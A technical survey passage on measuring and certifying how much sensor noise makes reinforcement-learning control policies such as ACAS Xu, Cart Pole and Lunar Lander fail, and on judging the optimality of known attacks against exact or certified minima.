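Suppose the lowest minimum so far is 0.8%. The model predicts 0.9% for state A with an uncertainty of 0.1%, and 1.2% for state B with an uncertainty of 0.6%. A has a 16% chance of beating 0.8% and B has a 25% chance, so the method tests B even though its predicted minimum is higher. Raising κ strengthens the preference for uncertain states. With κ = 0.2%, the value falls to 0.1% for A but only to 16% for B.

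Every test runs a complete tree search, so choosing the states well can save a lot of time, but the model becomes slow after about a thousand tests. The researchers used this method for ACAS Xu. For the Cart Pole and Lunar Lander policies, whose starting regions are small, they used random or evenly spaced states.

The outer search has no proof behind it, so a more fragile state might lie between the tested ones.

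### Results for four systems

Krish and colleagues applied the search to Cart Pole, ACAS Xu, Dubins Rejoin and Lunar Lander. In Dubins Rejoin, an aircraft has to fly in formation with a leader without coming within 150 feet of it. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad, and it fails if it touches the ground more than 0.5 units from the centre or drifts more than 1 unit to either side. The ACAS Xu networks learned to imitate a large table of advisories and were not trained by reinforcement learning, but this makes no difference to the search.

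This table gives the lowest minimum the researchers found for each system. I recomputed the errors in physical units from the percentages and ranges of the readings.

| System | Search direction | Actions | Lowest minimum | Largest error allowed in each reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Backward | 5 | 0.6% | 385 feet in distance, 2.3° in each of two angles |
| Dubins Rejoin | Forward | 16 | 7.2% | 72 feet in each position reading |
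| Cart Pole | Forward | 2 | 1.6% | 0.077 units in position, 0.8° in angle, 0.16 in each velocity |
| Lunar Lander | Forward | 4 | 0.1% | 0.002 units sideways, 0.01 in height, 0.4° in tilt |

The ACAS Xu conversion uses the more precise figure of 0.634%. In both ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander, the noise affected only positions and angles, not velocities.

The recalculation matters most for Cart Pole, where the printed conversions don't match the percentage. The paper lists an angle error of 0.134 radians, or 7.7°, which is ten times too large. An error of 7.7° would be most of the way to the 12° limit, but the correct figure is 0.8°, so errors that are hard to see can make the pole fall. The printed position error is about twice the correct value, and the cart velocity error is just over half the correct value. For Lunar Lander, the printed sideways error of 0.01 is five times too large.

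Noise under 1% of the range was enough to make ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander behave wrongly, but Cart Pole needed 1.6% and Dubins Rejoin 7.2%, at least from the starting states tested. The abstract's claim that noise under 1% is enough therefore holds for only two of these four systems.

The percentages are a poor way to compare systems because they depend on the range chosen for each reading. Distances in ACAS Xu range up to 60,760 feet, so its 0.6% is an error of 385 feet, or about half a second of flight at the drone's speed of 800 feet per second. Positions in Dubins Rejoin range only up to 1,000 feet, so its 7.2% is an error of 72 feet, even though the percentages make it seem 11 times as robust as ACAS Xu.

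The Lunar Lander figure depends heavily on the starting state. The researchers deliberately started near the edges of the pad, and the most fragile start was 0.45 units from the centre, just inside the 0.5 limit. The table leaves out many other starts near the edges that led to a crash without any noise. The 0.1% minimum found there doesn't mean that noise of that size would cause a crash from directly above the pad. The paper also gives this system's horizon as 15 steps in one place and 30 in another. With four actions, the largest possible tree has about a billion paths at 15 steps and about 10¹⁸ at 30.

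In Dubins Rejoin, the researchers tested 16 starting points on a half circle 500 feet from the leader. The policy was most robust when the aircraft started almost directly behind the leader, probably because it can avoid a collision from there without turning sharply. Similarly, in ACAS Xu, with less than 1% noise, none of the collisions the researchers sampled could begin with one aircraft chasing the other from behind.

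### Which readings matter

An exact search can also show which sensors most need protection. Krish and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu analysis with noise on only some of the three readings: the other aircraft's distance, bearing (the direction in which it lies) and heading.

| Readings with noise | Lowest minimum |
|---|---|
| Distance | Above 10% |
| Heading | 2.25% |
| Bearing | 1.38% |
| Distance and heading | 2.14% |
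| Distance and bearing | 1.30% |
| Bearing and heading | 0.85% |
| All three | 0.63% |

Bearing is the most sensitive reading. An error of 5° in the bearing alone is enough to cause a collision, while it takes an error of 8° in the heading alone or more than 6,000 feet in the distance alone. Protecting the bearing sensor completely would more than triple the minimum noise needed to cause a collision, from 0.63% to 2.14%. Protecting the distance sensor would raise it only to 0.85%.

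Altering the distance reading as well as bearing and heading still lowers the smallest noise that causes failure, from 0.85% to 0.63%. A tester who checked each sensor separately would have found no failures below 1.38% and overestimated the system's robustness by a factor of two.

These figures are also consistent with each other. Letting an attacker alter more readings can never raise the true minimum, and it doesn't raise the minimum anywhere in the table. If the attack had got stuck in local optima, the table could easily have shown a higher minimum with more readings.

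### How the noise is spread over time

In ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin, most of the minimum-noise failures needed some noise at more than 75% of the steps. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, most needed it at fewer than half. At the remaining steps, the policy's normal action was already the one the attacker wanted.

In ACAS Xu and Cart Pole, the largest noise tended to come near the end of the trajectory, which fits Krish and colleagues' expectation that policies would become harder to mislead as they approached a failure. In Dubins Rejoin and Lunar Lander, it often came at the start, so an alarm that checks only for large errors near a collision could miss the most important one.

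Every failure the search found involved noise at more than one step. This supports searching whole trajectories, because testing each decision separately would not have shown how the errors combine. A single bad reading could still cause a failure, though, because the search returns only the path with the lowest cap. In the three-step example, that path has noise at two steps, even though a single error of 0.9% would also make the pole fall. Ruling out failures from a single error would require searching the same tree with noise allowed at only one step.

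The failing paths can also reveal a bias in the policy. In Cart Pole, the failures that needed the least noise tended to move the cart to the right and tip the pole anticlockwise. The researchers concluded that small noise affects the parts of the network that push right more than the parts that push left. They suggest retraining the policy on such failures and repeating the search to see whether the smallest noise that causes failure has increased.

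## Certified lower bounds when the exact minimum is out of reach

An exact search for ε* needs a short horizon, a small set of actions and a network that a complete verifier can handle. A driving policy that uses camera images may have a network the verifier can't handle, and a robot arm with continuous movements doesn't have a small set of actions. For such systems, researchers either accept a lower bound on ε* or prove something easier, such as a limit on how much the noise can reduce the reward. Several of the easier proofs apply only to a modified version of the policy.

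### TASC: raising the noise in steps

In December 2022, Wu and colleagues described a search called TASC (tree-based adversarial safety certification). It covers policies made of two networks, one that estimates from an image the state, including the positions of nearby cars, and another that scores each action from that estimate. The simulator supplies the true state, which shows whether a path is safe.

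The tester chooses a rising schedule of noise caps, such as 0, 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and 1%. At each node of the tree, a verifier lists the actions that noise within the current cap might cause. For an L-infinity cap, α,β-CROWN first bounds each output of the image network, which gives a box around the estimated state. It then bounds the score of each action over that box. The verifier can leave an action off the list if its highest possible score is below another action's lowest possible score.

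The search works as follows:

1. Follow the path without noise. If it is unsafe, return 0.
2. Move to the next cap and update the list at every node.
3. Wherever a list has gained an action, simulate that action and extend the tree below it.
4. If a path reaches an unsafe state, stop and return the previous cap.
5. Otherwise, record the current cap as certified and go back to step 2.

In the invented three-step tree from the exact search, the failing path that needs the least noise is LRL. It needs 0.4% at the second step and 0.7% at the third, so ε* is 0.7%.

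| Cap | Change in the lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | None | Certified |
| 0.5% | Right becomes possible after L | The new path is safe, so certified |
| 0.75% | Left becomes possible after LR | The pole falls, so TASC returns 0.5% |

Step 2 has to check the list at every node, because the paper's proof assumes that every list is up to date. According to the paper's description, the part of the tree below a node needs no further exploration if the node's list hasn't grown. Taken literally, this gives a wrong answer here, because the list after L is the same at 0.75% as at 0.5%. The search would never revisit LR, so it would miss the fall and certify 0.75%, which is more than ε*.

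Proposition 2 of the paper describes how close the answer is to ε*. If every list includes all the actions that noise can cause, the returned cap c is a valid lower bound. If the lists also contain no other actions, then

0 ≤ ε* − c ≤ γ,

where γ is the largest gap between neighbouring caps in the schedule. The second condition is completeness. (The printed definition of completeness repeats the one for soundness, but the proof uses the meaning given here.) Under this condition, noise within the next cap really can cause every action on the failing path, so ε* can't be above that cap. In the example, ε* must be between 0.5% and 0.75%. A schedule with steps of 0.01% would match the tolerance of the exact search.

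The experiments don't meet the second condition, because the box around the estimated state includes combinations of values that no noise can produce. For instance, noise might always shift the estimated positions of two cars together, while the box also allows them to move apart. The lists can then include actions that no noise can cause, so the results are lower bounds with an unknown gap to the exact minimum.

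Wu and colleagues tested TASC on three simulated driving tasks: a three-lane road, a two-way road and a motorway exit. A state was unsafe if the car hit another vehicle or came within one unit of it. They stopped each search at 500 nodes, though few reached that limit. The search explored less than 5% of the tree over 5 steps, less than 0.01% over 10 steps and less than 0.001% over 15.

The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because the 500-node limit is enough to guarantee them. This simulator normally offers five actions, so the full tree has 3,906 nodes over 5 steps, about 12 million over 10 and 38 billion over 15. Exploring at most 500 nodes keeps the explored share below 0.01% at 10 steps and below 0.001% at 15. The search seldom reached the limit, which is more informative. But a search also ends when it finds an unsafe path, so a small tree may mean that the policy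 is fragile or that the verifier's lists are too long.

Neither ordinary training nor training on attacked images produced policies with a meaningful certificate. Training with the verifier's own bounds worked better. The most consistent version trained the whole policy to keep its preferred action under noise and the image network to keep its estimates accurate. Because TASC gives only a lower bound, its results can't show how much of the improvement came from a more robust policy and how much from a network that is easier to verify.

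### Who was first

Krish and colleagues presented their 2024 method as the first to provably compute the smallest noise that makes a neural network controller unsafe from a given start, but Proposition 2 is more than a year older. With a complete verifier and a fine enough schedule, TASC can bracket ε* as tightly as a tester wants. The failing path at the next cap, together with the verifier's counterexamples, would also supply a failing noise sequence.

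Wu and colleagues expected the exact threshold ε* to be infeasible to compute in practice, so they reported only lower bounds and returned no minimal attack. Krish and colleagues used a complete verifier to compute the minimum for four systems, and returned the noise that attains each one. Their claim is fair for the computed minima but too broad for the idea of bracketing ε* with a tree of possible actions.

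### Certifying one action at a time

A much cheaper method checks only the states on the path without noise. Let r(x) be a certified radius, meaning that noise smaller than r(x) cannot change the policy's action in state x. If the cap is below every radius on a safe path, no action changes and the path stays the same. Therefore

ε* ≥ min over t of r(x(t)).

In the three-step example, the thresholds along the path are 0.9%, 0.4% and 1.2%, so this method certifies 0.4%. The true minimum is 0.7% because the action change caused by 0.4% noise is harmless. The method checks only three states, but it treats every changed action as a possible failure. In a long episode, a single state where very little noise changes the policy's action can reduce the bound almost to zero.

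SA-DQN, a training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, encourages a policy to keep its preferred action under noise. A verifier can then certify the action in each state. The certificate is deterministic and applies to the trained network itself. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the certificate fails at even one step of an episode, the resulting guarantee on total reward is either empty or impractical to compute.

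CARRL, by Lütjens, Everett and How, changes how the policy chooses. For an observation o that may contain noise, it takes the action

a = argmax over a of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Q(o + δ, a) ],

where Q is the network's estimate of future reward. The true state is within ε of the observation, so the inner minimum covers it. Suppose left scores 10 and right scores 8 at the observed state, but their lowest possible scores within the cap are 3 and 6. An ordinary policy goes left. CARRL goes right, with a guarantee that the network's score for that action in the true state is at least 6.

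That guarantee is only about the network's estimate, which may be wrong about the real reward and says nothing directly about safety. The verifier's bounds also become too loose for large inputs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, compared nine training methods but ran CARRL only on Cart Pole and a driving task with 25 input numbers, using L2 caps of 0.1 and 0.05. (This is Fan Wu's group. Junlin Wu led the work on TASC, and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik took part in both.)

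### Following a region of states

A tree of actions doesn't work for a policy with continuous actions, because each node would have infinitely many branches. Abstract interpretation instead follows a whole region of states at once. From a region S(t), it computes a region S(t+1) that contains every state the system could reach in one step under noise within the cap. The total reward is then at least

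Σ min over x in S(t) of R(x),

where R is the reward for one step. If none of the regions touches the unsafe set, the calculation also proves safety.

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) built a training method called CAROL on this idea. CAROL learns a model of the environment, follows regions through the model and the policy, and trains the policy to raise the certified reward. They tested it on four simulated robots with continuous actions. The certificate covers the trained policy without smoothing, but extending it to the real environment requires allowing for the learned model's errors, which data can bound only with some probability.

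The regions can also grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Consider an invented system with one number x as its state, where the policy's action is −(x + δ) and the next state is x plus half the action. The next state is therefore 0.5x − 0.5δ. With noise up to 0.1, the state never ends up more than 0.1 from its noise-free path. But a simple box method treats x and the action as if they could vary independently. If the box extends w on each side, the next one extends

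w + 0.5(w + 0.1) = 1.5w + 0.05.

After ten steps, the box extends 5.7 on each side, almost 60 times the true limit. More precise shapes can represent how the state and action depend on each other, but they require more computation. In this example, a method that represented this dependence would recover the true limit.

### Smoothing the scores

Smoothing needs no verifier, because it only runs the network many times. CROP adds random Gaussian noise to the observation and averages the scores:

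Q̃(x, a) = average of Q(x + Δ, a), where Δ has standard deviation σ in each reading.

The smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average. Averaging blurs the scores, so a small shift in the observation can't change them abruptly. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then no noise with an L2 size below

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

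can change the smoothed policy's action, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof shows that noise of size d can change σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d for any action. The best action can fall by d and the second-best can rise by d, so they can't swap places until d reaches half the gap between them.

For example, if σ is 0.1, q₁ is 0.7 and q₂ is 0.5, the radius is 0.026. The averages come from a finite sample, so the calculation has to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 samples and the 95% confidence level used in the experiments, it lowers q₁ by 0.012 and raises q₂ by the same amount, which reduces the radius to 0.023.

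A larger σ increases the first factor in the formula but also reduces the difference between the actions. In the Atari game Freeway, the best σ for one robustly trained policy was 1.0, which gave a radius of about 1.6 on a pixel brightness scale of 0 to 1. Noise within that radius could turn at most two black pixels white. Policies with ordinary training had small radii whatever the σ.

In Pong, the radius rose as the ball approached the policy's paddle and dropped after the opponent missed, so changing the action took the most noise at the steps that the strategically timed attack tends to target.

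Wu and colleagues also used the radii to search a tree. Replacing q₂ with the score of a less preferred action gives a lower bound on the noise needed to cause that action. The search then runs like the exact one, but with these bounds in place of exact thresholds, and produces a table of the guaranteed minimum total reward at each cap.

This search is older than both TASC and the work of Krish and colleagues. If the reward only recorded whether the policy had failed, the search would give a lower bound on ε* for the smoothed policy rather than ε* itself, because the radii may underestimate the noise needed to make the policy take each action.

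For one robustly trained Freeway policy with σ = 0.75, the search guaranteed a score of at least 2 over 200 steps under L2 noise up to 1.2 at every step. With σ = 1.0, the guaranteed score was only 1. The searches took from a few hours to four or five days. In Cart Pole and the driving task, where almost every step earns reward and the search can discard few paths, the horizon was only 10 steps.

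The confidence level needs care. If each state's radius holds with probability 1 − α, and the search relies on N states where the attacker could change the action, the whole result holds with probability

(1 − α)^N.

At the experiments' setting of α = 0.05, this confidence is 60% for 10 states and 0.6% for 100. The paper argues that N is usually small because real attackers can alter only a few steps, but its guarantee allows noise at every step. Reaching 95% confidence over 1,000 states requires lowering α to about 0.00005, which raises the sampling allowance from 0.012 to only 0.022 with the same 10,000 samples.

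The smoothed policy is also slow to run. It averages 10,000 noisy copies of the observation before each action, which took 2 to 9 seconds in these experiments.

### Smoothing the whole episode

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds one random noise sample to each observation and lets the policy act on the result. It certifies the outcome of the whole episode and allows individual actions to change. Suppose the smoothed policy achieves some outcome, such as keeping the pole up for 200 steps, with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack with a total L2 budget of B, that probability is still at least

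Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

If p is 0.99 and σ is 0.2, the guarantee is 91% for a budget of 0.2 and 25% for a budget of 0.6.

The difficult part of the proof is handling an attacker who sees how the policy reacted to its earlier random noise and uses that to plan the next perturbation. CROP includes a simpler smoothing method for whole episodes, but its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adapts this way. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting gives no advantage in the worst case. An attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget on one reading at the first step can do just as much damage to some policy in some environment.

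They also constructed a one-step game that attains the bound, where the policy wins if the first reading plus the random noise is below a threshold. No better formula is therefore possible without further assumptions about the policy or the environment.

The formula works for any yes-or-no outcome, including a safety failure. In Cart Pole, the policy earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, so the certified reward is a sum of survival probabilities. Kumar and colleagues estimated these from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence for all 200 steps together. Each episode took 0.13 to 0.20 seconds, so a certificate took about half an hour or less. The method needs no model of the environment, and it also worked with continuous actions in a task where a car must climb a hill.

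The sample size limits the certificate even if the policy never fails. With no failures in 10,000 episodes, p is at least 0.9997 at 95% confidence. This bound gives a guarantee of 92% for a budget of 2σ and 28% for a budget of 4σ.

This result differs in kind from a lower bound on ε*. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a smoothed policy usually has some tiny chance of failing even without an attack, which would make its ε* 0. The useful measure is instead the policy's probability of failing under attack.

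In Cart Pole and a single round of Pong, the smoothed policies' certified reward was higher than the reward unsmoothed policies earned under an actual attack. For a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player scores 21 points, the certificate was too weak to be useful. This is because the formula allows for an environment where one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but each round of Pong depends very little on the previous one.

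### Certifying average and risk-averse rewards

ReCePS (Mu and colleagues, 2024) directly certifies the expected total reward of a smoothed policy. An attack changes the probabilities of the possible trajectories, but the smoothing noise limits how much. ReCePS searches for the lowest expected reward among all probability distributions within that limit. Li and colleagues describe the method and extend it.

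One measure of the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference that the attack can make to the probability of any event. For a perturbation of size ε, Li and colleagues prove that it is at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

With ε and σ both at 0.2 and rewards between 0 and 1, an attack can lower the average reward by at most 0.38. A policy that averages 0.95 without an attack must therefore average at least 0.57 under attack. Policy smoothing gives a tighter bound of 0.74 when the reward is either 0 or 1. For L2 noise, ReCePS and its extension avoid this loss of tightness by using a different measure of distance.

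An average can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify the quantity

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], which is roughly E[R] + (β/2) Var[R],

where R is the total reward and β is negative. Suppose one policy always earns 0.5 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their averages are equal, but with β = −0.6 the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.43.

The researchers trained policies with different values of β and certified them with 99% confidence. In Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and a machine maintenance problem, training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bounds, even when the certificate was for the plain average. The bounds improved as β decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8.

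The maintenance problem suggests why. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so misreading a badly worn machine is less likely to prevent the repair. An overly risk-averse policy repairs the machine so early that the extra cost outweighs this benefit.

In the Lunar Lander tests, which used σ = 0.05 and budgets of up to 1, the L1 bounds mean little above a budget of 0.2, where the total variation limit is already 95%. Li and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for an L2 budget, and an L1 budget is at least as strict, so their result probably covers the budgets tested here, though Li and colleagues don't give this argument. Li and colleagues' printed pseudocode also applies the exponential at every step, when it should apply it once, to the total reward.

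Policies can also be trained to have larger certified radii in individual states, which improves the guarantee for the episode. Wang, Moore and colleagues did this in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) and reported up to twice the certified expected reward of policies trained with ordinary Gaussian noise.

### Comparing the certificates

| Method | What it certifies | Policy | Confidence | Noise budget |
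|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASC, L-infinity noise | Safety from one start | Original | Certain | Per step |
| SA-DQN | The action in one state | Original | Certain | Per step |
| CARRL | The network's estimate of future reward | Original network with a cautious rule | Certain | Per step |
| CAROL | Total reward | Original | Depends on the learned model | Per step |
| CROP, single state | The action in one state | Smoothed | 95% per state | Per step |
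| CROP, tree search | Total reward from one start | Smoothed | Falls as the tree grows | Per step |
| Policy smoothing | Expected reward or the chance of an outcome | Smoothed | 95% | Whole episode |
| ReCePS | Expected reward | Smoothed | Depends on the sample | Whole episode |
| Li and colleagues | Risk-averse reward | Smoothed | 99% | Whole episode |

"Original" means the trained network without smoothing, although several of these methods include special training. For a policy already in use, TASC and per-action checks give a lower bound on ε*. A certificate for a smoothed policy helps only if the operator is willing to switch to that policy, which may perform worse when there is no attack.

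### Converting between noise budgets

Noise of size ε at each of T steps has a total L2 size of ε√T. A certificate for a total budget B therefore covers every per-step cap up to

ε = B/√T.

Suppose policy smoothing gives an acceptable guarantee for a total budget of 0.2 over 200 steps. The guarantee covers an attacker who puts all 0.2 into a single step, but if the attacker can add noise at every step, it covers only a per-step L2 cap of 0.2/√200, or about 0.014.

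In the other direction, a certificate for a per-step cap of ε covers a total budget of at most ε, because the attacker could use the whole budget at one step. Converting a total budget of 0.2 to a per-step cap and back leaves a total of only 0.014. Each conversion is valid but loses information, so it is better to certify the relevant type of budget from the start.

Converting the bound from the L2 norm to the L-infinity norm weakens it further. An error of e in each of four readings has an L2 size of 2e, so the per-step L2 cap of 0.014 covers an L-infinity cap of only 0.007. For an 84-by-84-pixel image, the same total budget of 0.2 over 200 steps covers an error of about 0.00017 in each pixel, less than a twentieth of one brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

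The units also have to match. CROP's Cart Pole experiments use raw readings, so its L2 radii combine position, angle and velocity without a common scale, and a single radius doesn't correspond to any one percentage of the ranges that Krish and colleagues use. An error of 0.05 in the raw angle is 0.05 radians, or 2.9°, which is 6% of their range for the angle. The same raw error in the cart's position is only 1% of the position range.

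## Judging an attack against the certified minimum

Suppose three attacks on a Cart Pole policy need 6%, 7% and 9% noise to make the pole fall from the same start. The first is the best of the three, and the ranking is the same whatever the value of ε* for that start. If ε* is 5.9%, the first attack is nearly optimal. If ε* is 0.6%, all three use at least ten times as much noise as necessary, and an engineer who relied on them and bought sensors accurate to 5% would have an unsafe system.

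Something like the second case has happened with simulated robots. In 2021 the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues was the strongest known attack on four standard tasks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) then introduced an attack called PA-AD. (This is Yanchao Sun's group, not the one that designed the critical point attack.) On the robot called Ant, an ordinary policy earned an average reward of −872 under the learned adversary and −2,580 under PA-AD, with the same noise cap. Two policies trained to resist noise had seemed much safer, earning 2,511 and 3,765 under the learned adversary, but they earned −1,296 and 220 under PA-AD.

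PA-AD splits the attack into two parts. A trained network, the director, chooses which action the victim should take. A second routine, the actor, then uses the gradient of the victim's network to find noise that pushes the victim as far towards that action as the cap allows. The director has less to learn than the learned adversary because it outputs an action instead of a whole false observation, which could be an image. However, the attacker needs the victim's weights to compute the gradient.

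These results prove that the learned adversary was far from optimal on Ant, but they don't prove that PA-AD is optimal there, because comparing known attacks can't rule out a stronger one. On another robot, HalfCheetah, PA-AD was not optimal, since it lowered the reward only to −356 while the learned adversary lowered it to −660.

### Measuring the optimality gap

A certified minimum gives a fixed point to measure from. If an attack needs noise a to cause failure in some case, its optimality gap is

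gap = a / ε*.

A gap of 1 means that the attack is optimal, and a gap of 3 means that it uses three times as much noise as necessary. A tester can measure the gap as follows:

1. Fix the policy, the starting states, the horizon, the norm (with the scale for each reading) and the unsafe set. Use the same ones for the attack and the exact search.
2. Compute ε* for each start. Leave out starts where the policy fails without noise or where no noise can cause failure within the horizon.
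3. Run the attack from each start at a range of caps, and record the smallest noise that caused failure. This is the largest noise at any step of the failing sequence, which may be below the cap.
4. Divide by ε* for that start, and report how the gaps are distributed.

Here are invented results for five starts:

| Start | Certified minimum | Smallest noise the attack needed | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
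| A | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| C | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| D | 2.5% | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| E | 3.0% | No success up to 12% | Above 4.0 |

The median gap is 1.5. There is no average because the gap for start E has no upper limit, and leaving E out would make the attack look better by dropping its worst case. Dividing the attack's lowest noise over all starts by the lowest certified minimum would also be misleading. The two figures come from different starts, and the resulting ratio of 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 hides the attack's poor results at D and E.

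A gap clearly below 1 means that the conditions didn't match or that the verifier has a bug.

### The Cart Pole comparison

Krish and colleagues made this comparison for one Cart Pole policy, using the strategically timed attack (a rule of thumb), the critical point attack (a planner) and the learned adversary (a trained network). They chose these three because the code was public and the designs are common. Each attack had 15 steps to make the pole fall, the same horizon as the exact search, which had found a minimum of 1.6%. They raised the noise cap and recorded how often each attack succeeded in 50 trials.

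In this table, the gaps and the angle errors follow from the published percentages.

| Attack | First success | Optimality gap | Angle error allowed at first success | Success in all 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary | 1.65% | 1.03 | 0.8° | 2.5% |
| Critical point | 13.2% | 8.3 | 6.3° | 18.5% |
| Strategically timed | 14.7% | 9.2 | 7.1° | 23.9% |

The learned adversary came within about 3% of the minimum. The other two attacks needed errors in the angle reading of more than 6°, half the 12° at which the episode ends. A tester who ran only those two would have concluded that the policy could tolerate errors of 6°, but errors of 0.8° in the angle are enough to make it fail when combined with matching errors in the other readings.

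The last column shows how reliable each attack is. To succeed in every trial, the learned adversary needed noise about 1.6 times the certified minimum, the critical point attack 11.6 times and the strategically timed attack 14.9 times. Krish and colleagues call this level "guaranteed failure", which is too strong a term for a heuristic attack, because 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 94%.

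The strategically timed and critical point attacks usually needed noise at about 8 of the 15 steps. The learned adversary added noise at all 15, while the exact search found failing sequences with noise at as few as 6.

### How far to trust the comparison

The two attacks with large gaps were designed to disturb few steps, not to use little noise, so it is unsurprising that they need a lot of it. The gaps of 8.3 and 9.2 show that these attacks are a bad way to estimate ε*, but not that they are bad at the task they were designed for.

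The comparison doesn't settle which method is best, even on the number of steps with noise. The exact search doesn't minimise that number, so its 6 steps are not a proven minimum. A search that did minimise it might find a failure with fewer, particularly if it could use 13% noise. The short horizon may also have put the two attacks at a disadvantage, because both are designed to add noise only at favourable steps and there were only 15 steps to choose from.

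The paper rounds the Cart Pole minimum to 1.6%, so the true value could be anywhere from 1.55% to 1.65%, which puts the learned adversary's gap between 1.00 and 1.06. The learned adversary didn't succeed at a cap of 1.6%, but if the true minimum is 1.64%, no attack could have succeeded at that cap. It may therefore have been optimal to within the precision of the search. Rounding makes little difference to the other two attacks, whose gaps stay between 8.0 and 9.5.

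There is a more serious ambiguity in the paper's description of 50 trials for which the exact search had found a minimum of 1.6%. This could mean 50 runs that all had that minimum, or 50 starts among which the lowest minimum was 1.6%. In the second case, the gaps at first success would mix different starts, as in the invented example. Some starts might also have a true minimum close to 2.5%, which would make the learned adversary more reliable than the table suggests. Reporting the gap for each trial would have removed this doubt.

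The result also depends on how the attack is implemented. Krish and colleagues describe the strategically timed attack as using projected gradient descent, whereas Lin and colleagues had used the Carlini–Wagner optimiser, which tries to keep the noise small. The gap of 9.2 was measured with the version and settings that Krish and colleagues ran, and another version might do better.

Finally, this is one policy for a system with four readings and two actions. That is close to the easiest case for a learned adversary, because the adversary outputs only four numbers at each step.

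A ranking alone would have put the learned adversary first by a wide margin, but it could not have shown whether the attack's 1.65% noise was close to the minimum or five times larger. The exact search found the minimum and so showed that the attack was nearly optimal.

### When only a lower bound is available

For most systems nobody can compute ε*. If a certificate gives a lower bound L, and the best attack so far needs noise b, then an attack that needs noise a has a gap in the range

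a/b ≤ gap ≤ a/L.

Suppose an attack needs 2.0% noise, another attack has succeeded at 1.6%, and a verifier has certified the policy up to 0.5%. The first attack's gap is between 1.25 and 4, and these figures are not enough to narrow the range. If ε* is 1.6%, the certificate is loose and the attack is fairly good, but if ε* is 0.5%, the certificate is exact and the attack uses four times as much noise as necessary.

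A tighter certificate can resolve this. If the verifier later reaches 1.5%, the gap is at most 1.33, which is good enough for many purposes even though ε* is still unknown. The certificate has to cover the policy that was attacked, because a bound for a smoothed policy doesn't limit the gap of an attack against the original. It should also use the same norm as the attack, because converting it to another norm lowers L and widens the range.

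Both the attack and the certificate can be far off at once. *E-Globe* (2026) measured how low noise of a fixed size could push the margin of single networks. On 10 images of handwritten digits, where an exact solver gave the true answer, some fast certified bounds were off by as much as 9.69 times at the larger of two noise levels. On 100 colour images, projected gradient descent took an average of 0.002 seconds but often left a gap of more than 0.2, and it gave no bound for images where it found no failure. A new method in the same paper kept the gap below 0.005. These gaps are in the margin, not in the noise needed to cause failure, so the numbers don't apply to ε*.

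### Testing attacks on problems with known answers

Another option is to test the attack on a problem small enough to solve completely. Sun and colleagues used a decision process with two states and three actions. The attacker could move the policy's action probabilities in the first state by at most 0.2 in the L2 norm. The allowed probabilities form a disc, so one can calculate the victim's reward at every point and find the true worst case. PA-AD found this worst case, but three rules of thumb from earlier attacks each led to a different point on the edge of the disc and missed it.

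The paper gives the rewards and probabilities for this process, which are enough to calculate how far simple versions of such rules miss. Rewards here are counted from the first state and discounted by a factor of 0.8 per step.

| What the attacker does in the first state | Victim's expected reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.56 |
| Makes the policy's most likely action as unlikely as possible | 1.59 |
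| Changes the probabilities as much as possible, measured by KL divergence | 1.69 |
| Makes the worst action as likely as possible | 1.41 |
| Finds the true worst case | 1.38 |

Two of the rules help the victim. The policy's most likely action loses one unit of reward immediately, but has an 80% chance of leading to the second state, where rewards are higher. The policy takes the worst action in the long run only 21.5% of the time, and that action leaves the victim in the first state 90% of the time. The quickest way to make the probabilities very different is to remove this rare action almost entirely, which helps the victim. Making the worst action more likely does about 82% of the possible harm. It doesn't do more because it takes probability equally from the other two actions, and taking it all from the best one would be more harmful.

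This test checks only whether an attack has the right objective. The attackers changed the probabilities directly, so the test doesn't show whether an attack can find noise that achieves that objective. It also has only one state to attack, so it can't expose weaknesses that appear when the attacker has to plan over many steps.

In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the lowest possible reward is −200, so attacks can be judged against that limit. After the same amount of training, PA-AD reduced a policy's reward to −199.45, while the learned adversary reduced it only to −128. The learned adversary was far from optimal on this task, which has just two readings, even though it nearly matched the certified minimum in Cart Pole. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to Mountain Car's sparse rewards, which give an attacker little to learn from.

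In Pong, PA-AD reduced one policy's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale of 0 to 1. No attack with that cap could have lowered the score further, but a smaller cap might have been enough, so the result is only an upper bound on the noise needed. When an attack leaves the score above the lowest possible value, we can't tell whether the attack was too weak or the policy is robust to noise of that size.

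They also compared the two attacks on Cart Pole, where both reduced the reward by the same amount, and took this as a sign that both had found the optimum. This is weaker evidence than the Mountain Car result, because two attacks can reduce the reward equally without either being optimal.

### Calculating the worst case with a model checker

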